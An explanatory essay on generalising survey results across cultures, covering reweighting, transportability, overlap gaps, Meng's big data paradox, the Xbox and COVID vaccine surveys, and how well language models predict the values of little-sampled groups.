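The company can't see the last column. A's raw figure is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 per cent. Using B's shares instead gives 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 per cent. That would be correct if rural people in B had the same views as rural people in A. But only 20 per cent of rural people in B say yes, so the true figure is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35 per cent. The raw figure was 29 points too high, and the correction removed 15 of those points.

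Reweighting can also make an estimate worse. If 60 per cent of B's rural people said yes, the true figure would be 63 per cent, almost the same as A's raw figure, and the corrected estimate would be 14 points off. The company could not tell from A's data whether reweighting had helped or hurt.

### When the formula gives the right answer

Write Y for a person's opinion, X for the traits that define the subgroups, and S for the person's culture, A or B. The formula is then

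E[Y | S = B] = Σₓ P(X = x | S = B) × E[Y | X = x, S = A]

It gives the right answer under four conditions:

- Overlap: every kind of person in B also occurs in the sample from A. In symbols, P(X = x | S = A) > 0 wherever P(X = x | S = B) > 0. Many statisticians call this "positivity".
- Exchangeability: people alike on the measured traits have the same distribution of opinions in both cultures, or Y ⊥ S | X, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". To predict an average, the company needs only the subgroup means to match.
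- Known target shares: the company knows P(X = x | S = B), usually from a census.
- Same meaning: people with the same opinion give the same answer in both cultures. If R is the recorded answer, R ⊥ S | Y, X.

Oh and colleagues add that taking part mustn't change anyone's answer. A daughter who answers in front of her parents, for example, may say what they want to hear.

In the example, exchangeability fails because rural people in B differ from rural people in A. It can also fail within a single culture when the trait being measured, such as an opinion, affects whether people take part. Oh and colleagues point out that if everyone who is obese avoids a health study because of their weight, the study will find no obesity in any subgroup, and no reweighting can recover the true rate. The company could have this problem at home, since people who think a machine should not advise families may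 ignore a survey from an AI company.

Researchers most often have data on age and sex, but correcting for these traits may not be enough. Oh and colleagues reweighted a health study of 10,030 Korean adults aged 40 to 69, which had recruited too many people in their sixties. The correction raised the estimated smoking rate from 25.7 to 26.5 per cent, but the rate was 29.7 per cent in a nationally representative survey from the same year. Oh and colleagues suggest that the study also differed from the population in traits they hadn't adjusted for, perhaps wealth or education. They recommend describing a corrected sample as matching the population on the named traits, not as "representing" it.

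Adjusting for more traits makes overlap harder to achieve. If the company sorts people into five age bands, two sexes, four levels of schooling, urban or rural homes and three types of household, it has 240 subgroups. A thousand respondents would average about four to a subgroup, and many subgroups would be empty. Oh and colleagues therefore advise leaving out any trait that affects who takes part but not what they answer. The company could also use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which estimates each subgroup's mean with a regression model, so that the estimate for a subgroup with two respondents also draws on data from similar subgroups.

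Culture is the hardest trait to include. If the company counts "grew up in B" as a trait, the only people in A's sample who have it are a few emigrants, who may be unusual, so overlap fails almost completely. If the company leaves the trait out, it has to assume that growing up in B makes no difference to people's opinions once their age, schooling, home and household are the same. For the question about the daughter, that means assuming that local customs affect the answer only through those traits.

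The target shares are easier to obtain, though they may be incomplete. A census might report how many people in B are rural and how many are over sixty, but not how many are both. Statisticians can then adjust the sample to match each total separately. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) covers the case where researchers have only such summary figures for the target and the figures are uncertain. In the example, urban and rural people in A are 30 points apart, so an error of five points in B's urban share would change the corrected figure by only 1.5 points, less than a ninth of the error from assuming exchangeability.

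Some AI researchers have adapted the method to annotators, the people who label the text that models learn from. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends using social science to identify which traits affect people's labels, collecting those traits from the annotators, calculating weights from a census or a good survey, and using the weights in training. In its experiments, models trained to detect offensive language did worse when the pool of annotators was unrepresentative, and replicating some of the existing labels brought the models' predicted probabilities closer to the population's judgments. Replication avoids the cost of collecting new labels, but it can only increase the weight of people already in the pool.

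### Groups with nobody in the sample

Now suppose B is 30 per cent urban, 50 per cent rural and 20 per cent nomadic herders, and A has no herders at all. If the urban and rural figures from A carry over to B, these two groups contribute 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 41 points to B's total. The total could then be anywhere from 41 per cent, if no herder says yes, to 61 per cent, if every herder does. The company can't narrow this range without making an assumption about herders or talking to some.

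*Positivity* (2022) explains why a larger sample wouldn't help. A sample may lack some kind of person by chance, as when a thousand Americans include no widowed farmers under thirty. More data would eventually fill that gap, and until then a regression model can estimate the missing mean from similar people. A gap is structural if the sampled population has no such people. A model will still produce a figure for herders, but the figure will depend entirely on the modeller's assumptions.

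*Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common ways around a structural gap. The company could limit the target population to the people it can predict and report that 51 per cent of B's settled population say yes, but that leaves out the people it knew least about. It could instead drop the trait that causes the gap and count the herders as rural, which gives 49 per cent for all of B. This works only if herding makes little difference to people's views on daughters leaving home. The paper proposes combining a statistical model with a simulation, but to simulate the herders, the company would need information about them from outside the sample.

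The range from 41 to 61 per cent is an example of what the economist Charles Manski called partial identification, where the data narrow an answer down without settling it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting with no assumption about the missing answers, because this gives the most credible result. For a yes-or-no question, the width of the range then equals the share of people whose answers are missing, here 20 per cent. At the other extreme, the company could assume that the missing people resemble the others, which gives a single figure but may be hard to believe. Between these extremes, it might assume that the share of herders who say yes is within 20 points of the share among A's rural people, and so between 20 and 60 per cent. B's figure would then be between 45 and 53 per cent.

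*Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) describes a procedure for applying an experiment's results to a population that its sample only partly represents. The researchers divide the target population into people whom the sample represents well, poorly or not at all. They use weights to estimate the result for the well-represented people, then try a range of assumptions about everyone else to see how much the overall result changes.

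Ranges of this kind are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up because the results were so conservative, and Manski later applied the idea to causal questions. The company is worse off than Cochran, because its 20-point range depends on A's urban and rural figures carrying over to B. Without that assumption, all of B's answers are missing and the range is 0 to 100 per cent. WEIRD societies hold about 12 per cent of the world's people, so even if the company knew that exactly 64 per cent of people there would say yes, it could conclude only that between 8 and 96 per cent of humanity would.

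A wide range may still be enough for a decision. If the company would urge the daughter to decide for herself only where two thirds of people supported this, it would not do so in B, where support is at most 61 per cent whatever the herders think. If a simple majority is enough, the company needs to find out what the herders think.

### Drawing where the cultures differ

The company needs a way to decide which figures carry over. In *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022) argue that researchers should write down how they think the data arose, because lists of threats to validity and ever larger cross-cultural datasets aren't enough. Researchers can do this with a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. They can then use simple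 rules to work out which statistical adjustment they need and how far a result generalises. Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath apply the approach to simulated and real data, projecting estimates from one population to another and comparing populations, and they show how to include differences in measurement in the diagram.

*Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* presents the framework as a short set of guidelines. Researchers should first describe the population differences that matter for the study, then state exactly what they want to know about each population, such as the probability that a child aged five to ten can solve a certain task. They then work out how a sample could reveal this and draw the diagram that connects the two.

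Pearl and Bareinboim had already developed the mathematics for carrying experimental results from one population to another, which they call "transportability". In *External Validity* (2014), they add a marker, S, to the causal diagram to represent the difference between the populations. An arrow runs from S to every variable whose causes might work differently, or have a different distribution, in the two populations. A missing arrow from S to a variable is therefore an assumption that the variable is determined in the same way in both.

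For the company, the simplest diagram has one arrow from where people live to their opinion about the daughter. If the only arrow from S points to where people live, then A and B differ in how many people are rural but not in how rural life affects opinions, and the poststratification formula is correct. If another arrow runs from S straight to the opinion, perhaps because B has its own customs about daughters, the formula may fail, and no amount of data from A will show what to use instead. Pearl and Bareinboim note that if S points to every variable, the populations share no mechanism and neither can provide information about the other.

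The researcher also has to know what a trait stands for. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York. The researchers haven't recorded age, which affects how people respond to the treatment, but they have recorded language skills, which vary with age and have no effect of their own. Language skills turn out to differ between the cities. If New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier in life and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the average effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If New Yorkers acquire the skills at the same ages but are older on average, the doctors may need to reweight the results. The recorded data can't show which explanation is right. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over to another population depends on causes and can't be worked out from statistics alone.

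"Rural" could be a stand-in of this kind in the company's survey. Suppose people's opinions really depend on whether their family needs everyone's labour to work its land. In both cultures, 10 per cent of people in such families say yes, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else. No urban family works land. In A, half of rural people belong to families that do, so 40 per cent of rural people say yes. In B, five sixths do, so only 20 per cent say yes. These figures match the table, and A's data fit this explanation exactly.

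If the company had asked about family land as well, it could have corrected its estimate completely. About 58 per cent of people in B belong to families that need everyone's labour, so the formula gives

0.58 × 10 + 0.42 × 70 ≈ 35 per cent

which is the true figure. The company would need to know how many such families B has, but wouldn't need to ask anyone in B for an opinion. This is an encouraging result for projection, and a good reason to study how families in B live before choosing what to ask in A.

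But the true figures fit another explanation equally well. Perhaps land makes no difference to opinions in B, and rural people there say no because their religious leaders teach that daughters should stay. In that case, asking Americans about land won't correct the estimate, because A's sample contains nobody who grew up with that teaching. The company can't tell from A's data which explanation is right.

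*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) says that investigators drawing these diagrams must include every path between S and the outcome unless they can rule it out from expert knowledge or the order of events. A doctor might know enough biology to rule out a path for a drug, but it is hard to imagine an expert confidently ruling out any direct influence of upbringing on an opinion about what a daughter owes her family. A diagram that follows this rule will therefore usually contain the arrow that stops the formula from working.

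Researchers in many countries have found that people sacrifice more for those they feel close to than for distant acquaintances. *Generalizability is not optional* reports the same result among Americans, but when the experiment was adapted for poor communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia, where few people could read, closeness had no independent effect on generosity. Several checks suggested that problems with the method couldn't fully explain the difference. A modeller who applied the American pattern to Bangladeshi data on closeness would have predicted differences in generosity that weren't there.

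*Identifying culture as cause* also points out that diagrams are useful for choosing which variables to adjust for but of little help with overlap. A diagram of opinions in A and B could be correct in every detail without showing that A has no herders. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. The benefit is that critics can see and dispute the assumptions, whereas researchers usually prefer, in Pearl and Bareinboim's words, to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

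### Whether the answers mean the same thing

The calculations so far take people's answers at face value, but people with the same opinion may answer differently in different places. *Methods in Causal Inference Part 3* (Bulbulia, 2024) treats this as a causal problem as well, using the example of a study that compares charitable giving across cultures. People in two cultures might give the same amount but report different amounts, because those in one under-report their giving to avoid seeming gullible and those in the other exaggerate it because employers prefer charitable people.

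A reporting error may leave the result of an experiment correct and still bias an estimate of the average. In another of Bulbulia's examples, runners finish a marathon in three hours if they train and four if they rest, but everyone reports an hour less than the truth. The difference between the reported times is still correct, at one hour, but both times are wrong, and so is their ratio. The company wants to know the average itself. If people in the farming district politely move their answers one point towards what they think the interviewer wants, the company's estimate for the district will be one point off, however many people it interviews.

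Cross-cultural researchers often test a questionnaire for "measurement invariance" by checking whether the same questions group together in each culture, whether each question tracks the underlying attitude equally strongly, and whether people with the same attitude give the same scores. Bulbulia argues that such tests can't diagnose these errors, because the errors depend on how an attitude causes an answer, and the researcher sees only the answers. Suppose everyone in the district adds half a point to every answer about independence. The data will look the same as if people there valued independence half a point more, so the questionnaire will pass the tests.

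The traits used for reweighting can also mean different things in A and B. "Rural" may describe a village of commuters in A and a farm two days' walk from a road in B. Bulbulia warns that census weights can't produce valid estimates for populations where researchers have measured such traits with error. For the company, this difference in meaning could violate exchangeability even if everyone understood the question about the daughter, because the formula would treat A's commuters and B's farmers as alike when their opinions may differ.

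In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses and developers train the model on those judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that these judgments often express no real preference, especially on complicated questions about values, and that developers should establish what the answers measure before they work out how to combine them. In particular, they should distinguish people who disagree from people who have no preference. If half the district has never thought about how a machine should advise a family, those people may pick the middle of the scale, and the company could mistake their indifference for moderate views.

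Bulbulia doesn't think these problems have a quick statistical fix. He writes that researchers can generally find out whether a question works the same way in two cultures only through slow, careful work with local experts. Until then, he advises reporting each culture's results separately or studying only places where the measures are reliable. He also warns against sampling widely for its own sake. If a vaccine works the same way everywhere, for example, a trial in one population is as good as a trial in all of them. This is sound advice for scientists, who can choose a narrower question. But the company has released its system worldwide, so if it studies only places where its questions work, it will still have to guess about the district.

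### What a small sample from the absent group can settle

No analysis of A's sample can show whether the company's correction worked, because A's answers would be the same whether 20, 40 or 60 per cent of rural people in B said yes. Oh and colleagues say that researchers using poststratification generally can't confirm exchangeability from the data they already have, and Bulbulia says the same about the match between a sample and its target. To check its correction, the company needs answers from some people in B.

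The company doesn't need to interview many people to check its corrected prediction of 49 per cent. If it interviews 100 people at random and the true figure is 35 per cent, the standard error is about 4.8 points. The prediction is then almost three standard errors too high, and the company has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the mistake at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If it already suspects that the rural figure is wrong, it could interview only rural people, and about 42 interviews would give it the same chance of discovering that 20 per cent of them say yes, not 40.

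A small sample is even more useful for a group with nobody in the original survey. In the version of B with herders, the company's range was 20 points wide, and interviewing another thousand people in A wouldn't narrow it. Suppose the company interviews 30 randomly chosen herders instead. The standard error for herders can be as large as 9 points, but they are only a fifth of the population, so they add at most 1.8 points to the standard error for B. The 95 per cent confidence interval for B would then be about 7 points wide at most, if the urban and rural figures carry over.

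The company can also combine the interviews with its predictions:

estimate = average prediction for B + average of (answer − prediction) among the people interviewed in B

In the example, the average prediction is 49 per cent. The people interviewed would say yes 14 points less often than predicted, give or take sampling error, so the estimate is close to the true 35 per cent. With 100 interviews, using the predictions reduces the standard error from 4.8 points to 4.3, about as much as interviewing another 24 people would. The gain is modest because where someone lives only weakly predicts how they will answer. Better predictions for individuals would increase the gain, but the estimate would be right on average even if the predictions were useless.

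AI developers face a similar choice when they supplement human judgments with cheaper ones from a model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) analyses training with a small set of human preferences and a larger set from an AI evaluator. The larger set is biased whenever the evaluator's preferences differ from people's. Developers can use the human answers to measure this bias, provided the answers come from the people whose preferences they want to know. A thousand judgments from Americans wouldn't reveal that the evaluator was wrong about preferences in the farming district.

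A validation sample can also show how far to trust predictions on questions that nobody in B has answered. Suppose the hundred people in B answer all thirty of the company's questions about family disputes, and the corrected predictions typically miss their answers by 13 points (the root mean square, which gives more weight to large misses). Some of that is sampling error of about 5 points. Since independent errors add as squares, the typical error of the predictions themselves is

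√(13² − 5²) = 12 points

The company could then expect its prediction for a thirty-first question to be off by about 12 points, assuming the new question resembles the others. A question about inheriting land might be much harder to predict from American answers than one about choosing a school.

The people in the validation sample must also come from the part of B that is in doubt. University students would be easy to recruit but, as White and Muthukrishna's results suggest, they would probably make the American prediction look better than it is. Even a random sample will not reveal that people have misunderstood the question, because their misunderstanding affects the validation answers too. So the company should use some of its interviews for longer conversations, asking people why they answered as they did and what they think the daughter is being asked to give up.

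## How corrected samples have done when the true answer was known

The company can't tell whether its corrected figure for the farming district is right until it interviews people there. Researchers who estimate election results or vaccination rates can check their work, because somebody eventually counts the votes or the doses. Their results are mixed. A poll of mostly young men estimated the vote of elderly women to within a point, while a survey with a quarter of a million responses a week was 17 points off on a simple question about vaccines.

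### Xbox users and the 2012 election

In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, Xbox players could answer a daily poll about how they would vote. In *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used the answers to estimate support for Barack Obama among all voters. They had 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Of these people, 93 per cent were men, compared with 47 per cent of the electorate, and 65 per cent were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19 per cent of the electorate.

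The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. The American magazine *Literary Digest* made a similar mistake in 1936, when it predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, who won only two states. It had received more than two million postal replies, mostly from its own subscribers and from people who owned cars or telephones.

Wang and colleagues could correct their sample because players had given their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote before answering their first poll. These traits divide voters into 176,256 subgroups, so there were only about two players per subgroup on average, and many subgroups must have been empty. The researchers therefore used the regression form of poststratification (MRP), with a term for each trait:

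log-odds of support = baseline + state + sex + age + party + 2008 vote + …

The estimate for a 70-year-old woman in Ohio who votes Democrat therefore draws on data from Ohioans, women, older people and Democrats, even if hardly any players were all four. The researchers took each subgroup's share of the electorate from the 2008 exit polls of 101,638 people.

On the day before the 2012 election, the corrected estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the actual result, in which Obama won 52 per cent of the two-party vote. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points. Among women aged 65 and over, Obama's estimated support was 49.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 in the exit poll. The gap was larger for some groups, such as white moderates, for whom it was 7 points. The exit poll is itself only an estimate, and this was a single election, but the correction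 produced good estimates from a poor sample.

The choice of traits probably explains much of this success. Once a model accounts for someone being a Democrat who voted for Obama in 2008, whether they use a games console adds little to the prediction. The sample also included some people of every broad kind. Women made up only 7 per cent of it, but that was still about 24,000 people, enough to estimate how women differed from men with the same politics. The model could not have estimated the effect of growing up in the farming district from a sample in which nobody had grown up there.

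The correction also depended on data from the target population that a census doesn't provide. Wang and colleagues say they used the exit polls because the government's population survey doesn't record party identification. They therefore knew how the electorate had answered almost the same question four years earlier. To match this, the company would need an earlier survey that asked people in the district a similar question about families.

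### Vaccine surveys in the United States

In the spring of 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had had at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey received about 75,000 every two weeks, and a poll by the news site Axios and the research company Ipsos had about 1,000 respondents at a time. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared all three with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

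By the end of May, the Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70 per cent, while the CDC's figure was 53 per cent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Census Bureau's survey was 14 points too high, and the Axios–Ipsos poll was off by 4.2 points.

The two large surveys had also weighted their answers. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education, which probably affects whether people get vaccinated. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80 per cent of the survey's American respondents had been to college, compared with 61 per cent of adults. Weighting lowered the survey's figure only to 79 per cent.

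Education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau's survey did adjust for it. People of the same age, sex, race and schooling may still differ in their politics or their trust in government, and both could affect whether they get a vaccine and whether they answer a government survey. Ipsos recruited people by postal address, gave internet access to those who had none, and included party in its weights. Of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two also missed the official figure, so being small was no advantage in itself.

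### Why a million answers can be worth five

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng had already worked out why size doesn't rescue a biased sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts with a population in which each person has an answer, Y, and a marker, R, which is 1 if the person responds and 0 if not. If a fraction *f* of the population responds, the sample's average is the population average of R × Y, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average leaves

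error = Cov(R, Y) / *f*

where the covariance measures how far responding and the answer go together. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). If ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, the result is

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

This identity is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as people's recorded answers are true. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and gets smaller as the population grows, but it need not be small in a sample of volunteers.

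Suppose the company puts its question about the daughter to the whole world online, as a choice between yes and no, and a million of the world's eight billion people respond. The fraction *f* is then 1 in 8,000. If humanity is evenly divided, σ is 0.5. Let ρ be 0.005, which most researchers would call negligible. The error is

0.005 × √7,999 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. The typical error of a random sample of *n* people is 0.5/√*n*, which comes to 22 points when *n* is five. A million answers are therefore worth about as much as five from people drawn at random. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error would nevertheless give the company 0.1 points either way. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox", because the more data people have, the more confident they become in a wrong answer.

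A correlation of 0.005 is enough to cause an error of about 22 points here. About 72 per cent of respondents say yes, although only half of humanity would. Roughly 720,000 of the four billion people who favour yes have responded, compared with 280,000 of the four billion who favour no, so people on the yes side were about 2.6 times as likely to respond. A survey that reaches mainly city dwellers with good internet connections could plausibly produce such a gap. If the company advertised more and received ten million answers, the error would stay at 22 points as long as the yes side was still 2.6 times as likely to respond.

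Meng based the figure of 0.005 on a large survey before the 2016 US election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump, so Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. If 1 per cent of eligible voters had responded with that correlation, their 2.3 million answers would have been about as informative as 400 from a random sample.

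Meng could calculate the correlation only because the true election result was known. Everyone in a sample has responded, so the sample contains no direct evidence about how their answers compare with those of people who didn't respond. Past elections can suggest a plausible correlation for the next one, but the company has no past results for the district.

Meng extends the identity to weighted averages, where the relevant correlation is the one that remains after weighting. A successful correction makes that correlation small. Xbox players differed from other voters in age, sex and politics, all of which are related to how people vote. After the correction, owning an Xbox apparently had little relation to whom someone supported. In the vaccine surveys, a correlation remained after weighting, so exchangeability failed.

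### The same survey in India

Facebook ran its survey in other countries too, and Yang and colleagues checked its results for India against the government's vaccination records from May to September 2021. They also checked a telephone survey by CVoter, an Indian polling organisation.

| Survey | Approximate responses | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, United States | 250,000 a week | 17 |
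| Household Pulse, United States | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos, United States | 1,000 per round | 4.2 |
| Facebook, India | 25,000 a week | 37 on average |
| CVoter, India | 2,700 a week | 14 on average |

Yang and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.004 between responding to the Facebook survey and being vaccinated. Because India has so many people, the middle term of Meng's identity was 224. With a standard deviation a little under 0.5, the identity gives an error of roughly 40 percentage points. In a typical week, the survey's 25,000 responses were only as accurate as a random sample of two people. The CVoter survey's 2,700 responses were only as accurate as a random sample of nine, so even a well-designed survey can have a serious bias if the people who don't answer differ from those who do.

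Only about 40 per cent of Indian adults used Facebook, compared with 87 per cent of Americans. Men made up 84 per cent of respondents, and still 66 per cent after Facebook weighted the sample by gender and one other trait. The weights relied on the gender in people's Facebook profiles, and in India people often share phones and accounts or give a false gender in public. About three quarters of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13 per cent of adults in the census.

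Better records of gender would have fixed only part of this. Every woman in the sample used Facebook, and giving these women more weight makes them stand in for women who don't. In the farming district, the daughter might answer an online survey on her phone while her mother and grandmother never see it. The company could match the district's mix of ages by giving more weight to the few grandmothers who responded, but grandmothers who use Facebook may have unusual views about daughters who move to the city.

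### Levels, trends and rankings

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the American Facebook survey, argue in *Big data, big problems* that critics judged it by the wrong standard. They agree that it overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect changes quickly and locally, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county. A constant bias doesn't matter for that purpose, because a survey that is always 17 points too high will still show a 5-point rise correctly.

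They also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate. In late March the ranking was poor, but few adults were eligible for a vaccine, so the states hardly differed. By early May the rank correlation with the official figures had reached 0.8. Matching the survey's ranking accuracy that summer would have required a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people. For the national vaccination rate, Bradley and colleagues estimated that the same survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

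This is a fair defence, and Yang and colleagues likewise found that the data measured changes over time better than levels. Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's identity treats all error as sampling error. If some people say they are vaccinated when they aren't, the resulting error appears in the identity as if it came from who responded, but better recruitment won't remove it.

A biased sample could therefore still help the company with some questions. If young people in a country are consistently more willing than the old to let the daughter go, an online survey might detect this even if it gets both averages wrong. But comparing places requires the bias to be about the same in each. The Facebook survey's error was about 17 points in the United States and 37 in India, so a comparison of the two would have been off by roughly 20 points. The company also wants to know what advice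 the district's people would accept, which depends on the averages themselves.

### One natural experiment in many countries

The election and vaccine surveys each concern a single country, while family size provides a test across many. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are often more likely to have a third than parents with a boy and a girl. Since chance largely determines a baby's sex, this works as a natural experiment. The economists Joshua Angrist and William Evans used it in 1998 to study how an extra child affects whether American mothers work.

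Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2021), in *From Local To Global*, repeated the analysis with census data from around the world going back to 1960, which gave them more than a hundred versions of the same experiment. This let them use the effect measured in some countries to predict the effect in another, then compare the prediction with the effect measured in that country's own census. For example, if having two children of the same sex raises the chance of a third by six percentage points in one country and by two in another, using the first country's figure to predict the second's gives an error of four points.

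The researchers tried to reduce these errors by adjusting for the traits of individual mothers, such as age and schooling, much as a pollster reweights a sample, or by using facts about the country as a whole. The errors were larger when the countries differed more in traits such as schooling and income, and using facts about whole countries reduced them more than adjusting for mothers' traits did.

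In the Moral Machine data, too, personal details explained little and facts about countries explained more. A company that samples only Americans can compare people with different levels of schooling, but its sample covers only one national income and one legal system, so it needs data from several countries to learn how opinions change with either.

Like Many Labs 2, the study predicts only a difference within each country, and the average number of children would probably have been harder to predict. On the other hand, having a third child depends on much besides values, including money, health and access to contraception. Where parents particularly want a son, they may try again after two girls but stop after two boys. Predictions based on an American pattern in which either combination encourages a third child would then be misleading, even if parents in both places loved their children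 equally.

### Tests closer to the company's question

None of these studies directly predicts a distant culture's values. The Xbox and vaccine surveys estimated figures for the same country they sampled, and the study of family size is about what people do. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) comes somewhat closer because some of its data concern moral judgment. The data come from two projects in which laboratories in different places repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies at 65 sites.

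The paper used the result from one site to calculate a range in which another site's result should fall, then checked how often it did. The ranges missed too often, both when they assumed the two populations were the same and when they adjusted for differences in traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of welfare-to-work programmes, in which differences in participants' traits explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between sites.

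The measured traits were still useful for estimating how wrong a prediction might be. Jin and colleagues put the difference in traits and the difference that the traits couldn't explain on a standard scale, and found that the unexplained difference was usually smaller. They therefore used the difference in traits as a limit on the likely error, and the resulting ranges were reliable and still narrow enough to be useful. If the same held for the farming district, the company could estimate its uncertainty from facts about who lives there, before asking anyone's opinion.

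But there is little reason to expect this to hold for the district. The laboratories were trying to copy one another, and the differences between them came from many small accidents. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold if recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. Going from American survey takers to families who farm together is a bigger change. Also, most of the experiments measured effects rather than average opinions.

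*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) predict attitudes country by country, but they test language models, which can draw on what they have read about a country as well as on other people's survey answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) gives such a model survey information about values, which improves its predictions on average. One item, an index of how much people value self-expression over economic and physical security, made the predictions much better for Japan and Sweden but worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

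## How well language models predict the values of little-sampled groups

The company could ask a language model what people in the farming district would say about the daughter and the job. The model's training text may include novels, sermons, news reports and studies of village life from the district's own country, so the answer doesn't have to come from Americans.

In silicon sampling, a language model answers survey questions in place of human respondents. Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, when they gave GPT-3 short descriptions of American voters and got answers with much the same correlations as the voters' own. GPT-3 is obsolete, and Americans are among the most surveyed people in the world, so that result is a poor guide to how well current models predict the values of little-sampled groups.

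### Answering as individuals and estimating the shares

The company could describe an imaginary resident of the district to the model, have it answer as that person, repeat this for a thousand such residents and count the answers. Or it could ask the model what percentage of the district's adults would choose each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first method emulation and the second estimation, and finds that the better method depends on the model.

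A base model is trained only to predict the next words of a text. Developers usually train it further, partly on human judgments, to make it a helpful assistant. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three open models, each in both versions, on 59 questions about economic issues from a survey of Americans. They used the models to predict the answers of the whole population and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. For emulation, each model generated free-form replies to an interviewer, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options.

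One of their measures of error is the total variation distance,

error = ½ Σ |predicted share − true share|

where the sum runs over the answer options. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the prediction correct. In the largest pair of models, the base version had an error of 27 per cent when emulating, and the assistant version had one of 43 per cent. When estimating, the assistant did better, with 19 per cent against 22. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger commercial model that the researchers tested only on estimation, had an error of 14 per cent.

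Guessing that equal numbers choose each option gives an error of 27 per cent, so the base model's emulation was no better than that guess on this measure. It was better on a second measure, which penalises near misses less.

The assistants' emulated replies were far more alike than the base models'. The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while the base models shrank them to roughly 70 per cent of their real size. An assistant asked to play a Republican may therefore produce a stereotype. If the company wants the district's average, it should probably ask a strong assistant for percentages. A base model might be a better starting point for a simulated panel of the kind Leike proposed, because the panel needs members who argue and differ. Outside researchers can't tell whether the strongest models show the same trade-off, because their developers don't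 release the base versions.

### Groups missing from both the survey and the text

A group absent from the company's survey may still be well represented in a model's training text. But people who write online, like those who answer online surveys, aren't a random sample of their community.

Some groups have never been surveyed and write little online. To predict the values of a farming community like this, a language model must rely on what outsiders have written about it or on what the model has learned about other farming families.

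In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) measured how closely models' answers resemble those of people in 66 countries and regions. They asked models to assign percentages to the answers to 144 World Values Survey questions, at first without naming a country. A score of 1 means the model's percentages match a country's exactly, and lower scores mean answers would have to move further along the scale to match. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. On a five-point scale, answers would have to move by an average of about 0.4 points to match the Americans and nearly 0.9 points to match the Egyptians. For most countries, the average of all the countries' answers matched more closely than the model's answers did.

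The amount of text from a country doesn't fully explain these scores. DeepSeek-R1 wasn't especially close to China, but it was surprisingly close to Mongolia.

The company could improve on these default answers by naming the district's country and asking in the local language. For China, the average score of eight models was 0.81 when Liu and colleagues asked in English without naming a country. It rose to 0.84 when they told the models to answer as someone from China, and to 0.86 when they also asked in Chinese. But GPT-5, the newest of the eight, scored almost no higher in Chinese than in English once it had been told the country. It may have used what it learned in one language to answer in another. If so, that is encouraging for groups whose language has few speakers, provided that somebody has written about them in a more widely used language. China is a poor test of this because people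 have written about it at length in both English and Chinese.

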